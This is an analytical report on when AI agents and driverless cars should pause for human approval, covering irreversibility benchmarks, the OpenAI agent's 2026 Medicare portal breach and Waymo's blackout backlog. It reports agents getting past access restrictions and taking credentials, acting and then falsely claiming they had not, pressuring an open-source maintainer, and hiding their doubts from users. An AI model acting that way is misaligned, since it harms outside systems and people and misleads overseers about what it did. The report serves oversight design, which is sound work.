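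The condition about outsiders matters because restoring a record doesn't undo its effects on them. Suppose an agent in a benefits office closes a claim and sends the claimant a letter. A caseworker can reopen the claim and remove the letter from the file, but by then the claimant may have read it and borrowed money at a high rate to pay the rent. If the agent publishes a confidential file, deleting it stops new readers, but people who have already read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message.

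*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's own state from the state of the world. A developer can always restore the agent to an earlier state by truncating its stored context, but can only partly reverse its effects on the world. After such a reset, the agent may have no record of a letter the claimant has already received.

### Whether agents stop before they act

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents hold back when they should, which is similar to recognising an irreversible action but not the same. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. It scores only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

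The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back 58.5% of the time on tasks that asked for a change, compared with 61.8% on tasks that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it hadn't.

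More recent models do much better when their tools show a warning sign. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out requests such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation, using a tool whose effects the agents couldn't undo. Two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied what the search revealed. When the search showed one reservation but reported two matches, 36 earlier agents still cancelled in 54% of runs on average. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always opened the second reservation and never cancelled.

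When the search returned one reservation with no sign of another, the same three models cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs. They couldn't detect the problem because the result looked just like a search with a single match. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if nothing an agent can look up distinguishes two situations, it will act without asking equally often in both. A better search tool can overcome that limit, but a more capable model can't. The same should apply to reversibility, since an agent can't take an expired backup into account if its tools never report the expiry.

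### When reversible steps add up

Actions that can each be undone when judged alone can together destroy data. Suppose an agent tidying a company's storage deletes an old backup, which seems safe because the live database still exists and anyone could make a new copy. Later it clears the live database to prepare for a new version, which also seems safe because there was a backup. Anthropic's study of tool calls rated each call in isolation, so it could not have detected a sequence like this.

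Researchers have proposed different ways of scoring a sequence. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a framework for military AI agents that nobody has yet tested in the field, gives the agent an irreversibility budget. Each action a gets a score ι(a) between 0 and 1, and the agent must pause for a person when

ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ) ≥ B

where B is a budget set by the commander. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead look for a way to reverse each step and score the sequence by its weakest one. Anything that affects the outside world irreversibly scores zero.

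These rules can disagree. If an agent takes ten steps that are each 90% reversible, POLAR scores the sequence 0.9, which passes its threshold of 0.8 however many such steps there are. Under Sahoo's rule, each step adds 0.1 to a running total, and a budget of 0.8 stops the agent at the eighth step. POLAR's weakest-link rule catches one bad step among many good ones but misses the slow accumulation of small losses that Sahoo's budget catches.

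Neither rule catches the problem in the storage example if the scores are fixed in advance, because deleting the backup makes clearing the database irreversible. POLAR can make a score depend on the current state, but a person must first specify that clearing the database is reversible only while a backup exists. Strict gating can also lower task scores. When Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, the average score rose in eight of the 18 combinations and fell in most of the others, in one case from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure task completion, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

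Some harmful combinations of actions are easier to anticipate than others. Reading a customer's record and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent can leak the record by putting it in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, every action that could send data out needs approval, unless the destination is on a trusted list. They applied the guard to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before the agent changes anything. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. The improvement depends entirely on treating web requests as possible leaks, and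 replaying recorded runs can't show whether a user would have refused the action.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task limits every later correction. An agent that reserves a new flight before cancelling the old one can still stop if something goes wrong. Putting the irreversible step last also gives a reviewer the most information when approval matters most.

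### Making actions reversible instead of asking

An operator can avoid many approval requests by making actions easier to undo. With staging, the agent works on a copy, which a person or an automated test checks before it goes live. A delay holds an email for ten minutes or keeps a deleted file for 30 days. A snapshot records the earlier state so that someone can restore it. All three reduce L, the unrecoverable loss in the first section's rule, so fewer actions are worth a reviewer's time. Claude Code applies this idea when it lets the agent edit project files without asking.

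Staging works only if the agent can't reach the live system. Replit separated its development and production databases after Lemkin lost his data. The copy must also resemble the live system closely enough that tests on the copy predict what will happen on the live system. Someone eventually has to release the change, so staging replaces many small decisions with one large one. That may be an improvement, because Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands.

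A delay is useful only if someone learns of the mistake before the delay ends. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for restoring what they had changed. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often, but they rarely told the user about the doubt. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search showed one match but gave a count of two, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of those runs. The user could have reversed the action but often had no reason to try. An operator who adds an undo function should therefore have the system notify the user automatically, since the agent may not.

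Restoring a snapshot can destroy work that people did after the agent's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a document and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the original removed both edits. A merge tool kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when both had changed the same line. The more a snapshot covers, the more later work restoring it can destroy. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback affects the entire development environment, including database changes and the agent's conversation history.

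A snapshot also has to exist before the agent acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a snapshot makes an action count as restorable only after the system has confirmed the save. If the save fails, the action returns to its stricter class and needs approval.

Payments and other outside effects are harder to reverse because the operator doesn't control the systems involved. Even finding out whether a payment went through can be difficult. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on workflows such as renewing a subscription, first normally and then with the confirmation message lost after the action had succeeded. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect in 53.3% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice.

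The main study used two small open models, so current flagship agents may recover more often. But no agent can infer from a missing message whether the payment succeeded. It has to query the payment service or rely on the service to recognise a repeated request. In three workflows, the receiving service recognised repeats by a unique key, and agents that sent the key recovered every time without creating duplicates. In five others, the service had no such protection, and every retry made without checking the outcome of the first request produced a duplicate.

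## The Medicare portal incident and harm to outsiders

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public statistics opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is an example of consequence transfer, because the agency had no part in the task and didn't know the agent was there, but its staff later had to investigate the intrusion and take the site offline.

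### What the agent was doing

OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. OpenAI intended the model to use published figures.

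The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then tried the Medicare statistics portal, which also blocked its access to some information, and got past the restrictions. These details and most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

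| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
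| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Some reports put the access on 18 June, which was still the date in California.

### Why the notice took so long

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old training and test runs, a review it started after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then took four weeks to tell Services Australia, using an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, which staff checked once a day.

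Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he thought sending partial information sooner would have been better. Despite the extra weeks, the notice was inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in late September it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

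During those weeks, anyone else who found the weakness could also have exploited it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years in the past, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If his figure is roughly right, an operator that finds such a weakness should report it the same day and send the details later.

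OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet unexpectedly. Kwon said this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The alarm shortened the delay in notifying the state, but an approval gate could have prevented the access.

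### What the inquiries have found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the review to examine reporting thresholds, the obligations of AI firms and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the government's documents, reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the findings.

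The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. It also told departments to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Some news reports describe these recommendations as more definite than they are. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further than the review and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Until legislation passes, companies decide for themselves whether to tell a victim, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce it in 2027.

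Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the federal police had not opened an investigation and no court has tested that claim. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it. The absence of similar reports from other companies is therefore weak evidence that their agents have behaved better.

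### What was exposed and who paid

The agent retrieved aggregate health statistics, internal files and credentials. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records, and the government believes no personal data was involved. This is plausible because the portal holds aggregate figures, but OpenAI's error about credentials is a reason to want independent confirmation. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than the email described.

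The incident took a lot of work to deal with, though ministers called its impact relatively minor. Analysts at Services Australia worked overnight, a technical team began fixing the portal's code, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, joined the investigation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that researchers and academics usually used the portal. They lost access when the portal went offline, though they had no connection with OpenAI's test.

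OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. It apologised to Australians in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that it committed money to improving the country's cyber defences. It was also spending more than US$500,000 a day to search for similar incidents worldwide and had notified over 100 organisations. But these consequences came months after the access, so they couldn't have affected whether the agent stopped in June.

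### Why operators ask too rarely

Consequence transfer skews the rule from the first section, under which review pays when p × d × L > c. Dividing both sides by p × d gives the smallest loss that justifies a review:

L > c / (p × d)

With the invented figures used there (a 1% chance of error, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and an $8 review), the threshold is about $1,333. An operator who bears only a share s of the loss compares s × L with the same threshold, and therefore asks only when

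L > c / (p × d × s)

If s is 10%, the operator asks for review only when the possible loss is above $13,333. Actions that could cause losses of between $1,333 and $13,333 go ahead without review, although review would save more than it costs.

Liability narrows this gap only if the victim finds out. Suppose outsiders discover the harm and recover their whole loss from the operator with probability q. The operator's expected share then rises from s to s + q(1 − s). If q is 20%, the share rises from 10% to 28% and the threshold falls to about $4,760. If q is close to zero, as it would have been for the Medicare portal without OpenAI's email, liability hardly changes the calculation. A duty to notify victims therefore also affects how often operators ask for approval.

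The operator also needs to know what its agent is doing. OpenAI could have stopped its agent in June but did not know about the access until August. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline but did not know about the breach until September, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Hugging Face, by contrast, detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop*. But an outsider that detects an intrusion can usually protect only its own system, and the agent may continue elsewhere.

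### Which triggers would have fired

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. One of these actions put pressure on an open-source maintainer, a person who looks after freely available software. The Australian case gives no such rate because it is a single incident from a search through an enormous number of runs, and the British rate may not carry over to ordinary use. The British figures still suggest that stopping an agent early is worthwhile, since stopping each of the 10 runs at its first unsanctioned action would have prevented the other nine actions.

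The table compares how four triggers apply to these two cases and to a third, in which a government agent, using its own agency's database, wrongly stops a benefit.

| Trigger | Medicare portal | Pressure on the maintainer | Wrongly stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a system the operator doesn't own | Fires | Probably fires | Misses |
| Data about people outside the task | Misses | Probably misses | Misses |
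| Message to an uninvolved person | Misses | Fires if the pressure came in a message | Misses |
| Refusal by another system | Fires | Unclear | Misses |

The first trigger would have fired at the Medicare portal, but also at every other website the agent visited. A research agent that needs approval for each page is useless. The operator could exempt public websites, but public tools sometimes return more than their owners intended. When an OpenAI agent used the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool, the system returned configuration details and operational logs. Ministers had at first described the agent's contact with that site as entirely normal.

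The second trigger would have missed the Medicare access because the files apparently contained no personal data. It could also come too late, since a system may be unable to tell whether a file contains personal data until the agent has opened it. To avoid this, the owner would have to label the data beforehand, and an agency that hasn't noticed a weakness in its portal may not have labelled its files either.

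The message trigger is the easiest to enforce, because software can hold a message for human review before it goes out. It would protect people from unwanted pressure or false claims, but it would miss an agent that copies files without writing to anyone.

A refusal is a better trigger for the Medicare case. The portal had already denied the agent some of the information it wanted, so if the agent had been required to stop and report the refusal, OpenAI would have lost little more than the answer to a test question. The rule would cause some false alarms, since websites also refuse requests when a page has moved or too many people are visiting. An operator could let the agent retry the same request or look for another published source, but require approval before it tries any other way into the system that refused it. The rule would still miss cases where a system fails to refuse a request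 it should. In Victoria, an OpenAI agent obtained survey statistics from a health agency's reporting system, and it remains unclear whether the agency meant them to be accessible.

All four triggers miss the case of the wrongly stopped benefit. The agent stays inside its operator's own system, uses data about the person whose claim it is handling and meets no refusal. A letter to the claimant would not count as a message to an uninvolved person. Yet the claimant never instructed the agent or agreed to the risk. The same was true of Robodebt, in which the government used data it already held. A government office therefore needs a trigger based on how an action affects people, in addition to triggers based on where the agent goes, which can catch trespass.

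### Who should be asked

The operator's approval cannot replace permission from the owner of the system being accessed, even though the operator is the obvious party to ask because it runs the agent and can make it wait for approval. If an OpenAI employee had seen the request in June and approved it, the agent would still have had no right to open the files. The operator's refusal should therefore be enough to stop the agent, but the agent should rely on its approval only for matters that are the operator's to decide.

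The system's owner has the authority to grant access and usually knows which data is public, but may take too long to answer. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and four more days to confirm the weakness. An agent cannot wait that long for every research question, so owners set rules in advance through passwords, permissions and published terms. When the Medicare portal rejected the agent's request, it was enforcing a decision the owner had already made. That refusal was clear without checking with anyone, though the agent could have asked the agency to reconsider.

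Owners' interests can also differ from those of the people whose data they hold. The tabled messages show that the agency's information security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. There may have been good security reasons for that, but it could also have delayed public disclosure. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports a national audit finding that the agency processed only 27% of its own confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Telling the owner therefore doesn't guarantee that affected people will hear about a breach.

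The people affected have the strongest claim to be asked, but asking them works only if the operator can identify them and there are few of them. An agent can easily hold a message to a software maintainer while its operator checks that the maintainer wants to be contacted. Services Australia handles personal information about more than 27 million people, and nobody can ask all of them about one query. For groups that large, legislation or a regulator has to decide in advance what an agent may do, and individuals need notice and a way to object afterwards.

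### Orders to stop an agent at an outsider's request

An outsider who knows that an agent is causing harm may still have no way to stop it. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or similar procedure, but *The Law of Stop* points out that such instruments rarely specify who may use it. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments the paper surveys contain binding requirements on stopping.

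The paper proposes three powers and duties that could support stop orders. Those responsible for an agentic system would have to stay able to halt it at each point where that is possible. An authority could order an emergency interruption at the infrastructure level, for example by cutting off the agent's computing service. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

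An outsider could use these powers by applying to a regulator or a court and showing that the agent was affecting the outsider's system or rights, and that the harm would be hard to repair later. The regulator or court could issue a short order against the operator, or against the infrastructure provider if nobody yet knew who the operator was. Hugging Face was in that position for four days. The order should specify what the operator must fix before restarting the agent, which none of the surveyed instruments covers fully.

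Such an order would not have prevented the Medicare access, because the agency did not learn of it until 84 days later. It would be more useful against an agent that keeps returning to a system or sending messages. Legal authority alone would not be enough. *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. For agentic systems, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop them. Two language models coded the incidents, so the 80% figure may be imprecise.

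How easily outsiders can stop an agent also matters. Anyone can press an escalator's emergency stop button because a trapped passenger can't wait for permission, but a needless stop can injure other passengers. If any outsider could halt an agent that pays benefits, a prank or a mistaken complaint could leave thousands of people without money.

Even a justified order can restrict more than it needs to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and restored them fully only on 1 July. A stop order for an agent should therefore block only what is necessary to end the harm, such as the agent's access to one website, and expire quickly unless a judge or regulator renews it.

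### Where to draw the limit

Nearly everything a government does affects people who didn't ask for it. If a council's agent schedules roadworks, each closure delays drivers who never agreed to it. If reviewers had to check every closure, they would see so many harmless cases that they would catch fewer of the harmful ones. Consequence transfer therefore needs a limit to work as a trigger.

One possible limit is the size of the loss. Most road closures delay each driver by a few minutes, but closing the only road to a dialysis clinic could make a patient miss treatment. The limit therefore has to apply to the worst-affected person's loss as well as the total. If 10,000 drivers each lose $1, the total is the same as when one person loses $10,000, but only the second loss is likely to leave someone unable to pay the rent. A limit on individual losses alone would not catch small charges that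 an agent wrongly imposes on a million people.

Consent works well as a limit between private parties but badly in government, where a tax assessment, for example, is lawful whether or not the taxpayer agrees to it. For a public agency, the better test is whether the person consented or the law authorised this particular effect. The council may close roads under its ordinary powers, so the lack of consent from drivers should not trigger a review. OpenAI had neither consent nor legal authority to open the non-public files.

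People also need less protection beforehand if they can quickly recover the whole loss. This overlaps with irreversibility, but a technically reversible action can still leave an outsider without a remedy if they don't know about the action or can't afford to make a claim. An operator should count a remedy only if the affected person will be told in time to use it.

An office could combine these limits by requiring human approval when an action affects an outsider in a way that neither consent nor law covers, or when it could cause someone a large loss that they can't recover in time. Most road closures would pass without review, but the closure outside the clinic would need approval.

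The Medicare case shows why the size of the loss can't be the only test. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low", so a trigger set for large losses might not have stopped the agent. But Services Australia made that assessment months later, after investigating what the agent had read. In June, the agent could not have known what the files contained before opening them, and the portal had already refused it access.

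## Waymo's requests for help during the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem to the Medicare agent, which carried on when it should have stopped. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. The taxis stopped at junctions and sent requests to remote staff to check whether it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

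The power cut was a case of distributional novelty because of its scale. Waymo had planned for single dark traffic lights and small outages, but not for hundreds of cars meeting dark lights on the same evening. Like the agents in earlier sections, which work through databases and browsers, a driverless car must either go ahead or wait for a person.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, a car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

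Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the car sends an assistant a specific question and the assistant replies with advice, which the car can use or reject. The assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. Each exchange typically takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to a general pool, according to a company letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). A car at a dark signal may therefore need an answer before it moves, even though it can reject that answer.

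In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo also reported that a message between a car and its US staff typically takes about 150 milliseconds to arrive. This excludes the time a car spends waiting for an assistant to become free, which was the problem in San Francisco.

Assistants can also give wrong answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The review rule in the first section assumes that a reviewer never turns a correct action into a wrong one, which is risky given cases like this.

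### The evening of 20 December

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some signals had failed by noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 PM, when requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level. It blames the rise on the scale of the outage but doesn't explain the timing. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, so unlit signals may have become harder to recognise, but Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing.

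Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to move it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

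Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Waymo has not published the number of requests, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer.

The waiting cars held up other people, including emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service, because cancelling new trips didn't clear the cars already stuck in the road.

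The power cut also increased the workload of people who might have helped. Emergency operators received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo's own facilities lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, which may have made it harder for cars to reach the assistants, though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

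Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without an effective response. The company dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

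### Why requests for help arrive together

An operator that plans its staffing from average demand implicitly assumes that the requests are unrelated. Suppose a company runs 500 cars, each with a 2% chance of asking for help in any given minute. The company receives 10 requests a minute on average. If the requests have separate causes, such as a badly parked van for one car and a fallen branch for another, the standard deviation is about 3. Ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, which would then be enough almost all the time.

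A power cut raises the chance for every car at once. If it goes from 2% to 10%, the cars send 50 requests in the first minute, a number that unrelated causes would practically never produce. The queue then grows, though more and more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. If B cars are waiting, the queue grows per minute by about

(500 − B)/10 − 20

The first term is the number of new requests from cars still moving, and the second is the number the assistants answer. Starting from an empty queue, the result is:

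| Minutes after the power cut | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 118 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 190 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 285 | 14 minutes |
| Eventually | 300 | 15 minutes |

Within half an hour, more than half the fleet is stopped, waiting for answers that each take 30 seconds to give. Doubling the staff would reduce the eventual queue to 100 cars, each waiting two and a half minutes. Halving the rate at which cars ask for help, with the original staff, would also reduce the queue to 100 cars, but each would wait five minutes. The company would need 25 assistants to keep up with 50 requests a minute, and on an ordinary day 20 of them would be idle at any moment.

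The real queue was probably harder to clear than this one. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while it is still blocked.

A surge in requests also changes the review rule, because c, the burden of review, includes delay, and each new request lengthens the wait for every car behind it. Unfamiliar conditions therefore raise both c and p, the chance of a mistake. Carrying on and asking may then both be unacceptable, so the operator needs a third option, such as having cars park before they reach the junction.

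Stopping is often the safe default for software, but a car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's new rules for driverless vehicles, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car could meet that definition while blocking other road users.

### What Waymo and California changed

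Waymo mainly tried to make its cars ask for help less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there cross dark traffic signals with fewer requests, and one such decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described further changes, including a triage system and more training for hotline staff. It declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published worldwide figures for both two weeks earlier.

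Marking a region as blacked out lets the cars handle the blackout as a known situation, but it doesn't prepare them for other emergencies. A mistake, such as marking the wrong area, affects every car there.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas when they should have stopped. In November its cars caused the opposite problem by blocking flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that it paused again the following week, before the rain arrived.

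Pausing the service early avoids the surge in requests for help, but the company needs a forecast to do it, and nobody can forecast when an earthquake will strike. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure.

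Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, to direct their cars to leave it within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The 30-second limit doesn't cover a car's own requests for help. For those, a company seeking a permit for driverless operation must describe what triggers a request and how quickly staff respond. A company could meet this requirement with figures from an ordinary day, so regulators should also ask for the response time when a large part of the fleet needs help at once.

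### How software can detect novelty

Waymo's alert detects a problem once many cars have asked for help. Software can detect that a single case is novel by measuring how far it lies from the training data, comparing the answers of several models, or checking how confident one model is.

A distance measure has to consider facts in combination. Suppose a benefits office compares a new claimant with past ones on age and number of young children. The claimant is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, neither of which is remarkable alone. But older claimants usually have fewer young children, so the combination is rare. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, takes this into account. For two features its square is

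D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the features. With a correlation of −0.6, D² is 11.25. If age and number of children were unrelated, it would be only 4.5. Assuming both features follow a bell curve, about one claimant in 280 is at least as unusual as the first figure implies, compared with one in 10 for the second. The office could send every claim above some value of D² to a person. A grandmother raising a toddler might be one of them. The measure covers only the features the office records, however, and it can't detect anything unusual about a claimant that isn't in the file.

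Disagreement among models can reveal gaps in the training data that a simple distance measure misses. Developers train several models on different samples of the data or from different starting points. The models tend to agree where they have seen many examples and diverge where they have seen few. If three out of five would approve a claim and two would refuse it, a person should review the claim. But models trained on the same records can share a mistake. If parliament changed the eligibility rules last week, all five may confidently apply the old ones.

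Confidence is the cheapest signal because most models already produce it, but a model can be very confident about something it has never seen. Take a simple model that estimates the probability that a household's monthly income, x, is too high for a benefit:

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 1,500)/250))

The model's developers trained it on incomes up to $3,000. At $1,750, just above the limit, it gives a probability of 73%. At $4,000, which is outside the training range, it gives 99.995%, because the formula uses the income's distance from the limit and not its distance from the training data. If most of the $4,000 is a one-off compensation payment that the office must legally ignore, the model is wrong, and a trigger based on distance from the training data would fire but one based on low confidence would not.

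### When to decline a decision

In 1970 C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who worked on machines that read text, published a rule for when such a machine should decline to decide. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, he showed that it should do so when

e > c / L

where e is the estimated chance of error, c the cost of asking and L the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, described in the first section, has the same form. Both assume that the person who takes over gets the answer right.

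Suppose a model reads handwritten account numbers on claim forms. Asking a clerk costs $2 and paying the wrong account costs $100, so the model should ask whenever its estimated chance of error exceeds 2%. If it is 97% sure of a number, going ahead would cost $3 on average, so it should ask. If it is 99% sure, going ahead would cost $1 on average, so it should go ahead. If a backlog raised the cost of asking to $5, the threshold would rise to 5%, and the model should also accept the number it is 97% sure of.

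Now the office introduces a new form with a different layout. The model's confidence is still 99%, but it misreads 20% of the numbers. Each number it accepts now costs $20 on average, ten times as much as asking a clerk, yet under the rule the model still accepts them. Chow proved that his rule is the best possible when the model's probabilities are correct, but an office can't assume they are when a case is new.

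### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to use a model's confidence without trusting it directly. It compares the model's scores on a new case with its scores on past cases whose correct answers are known. Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which introduced the KnowNo system. The language models KnowNo used are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

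In one example from the KnowNo paper, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo has a language model list possible actions as multiple-choice options and give each a probability. It keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks for help.

The developers set the cut-off from past calibration cases. Suppose they have 99 cases and want to keep the correct option at least 90% of the time. They note the probability the model gave to the correct option in each case, rank these values from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as the cut-off. If that value is 0.25, a robot that gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35 keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

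If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the correct option is kept. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, since a poor model only leads to a lower cut-off and more requests for help.

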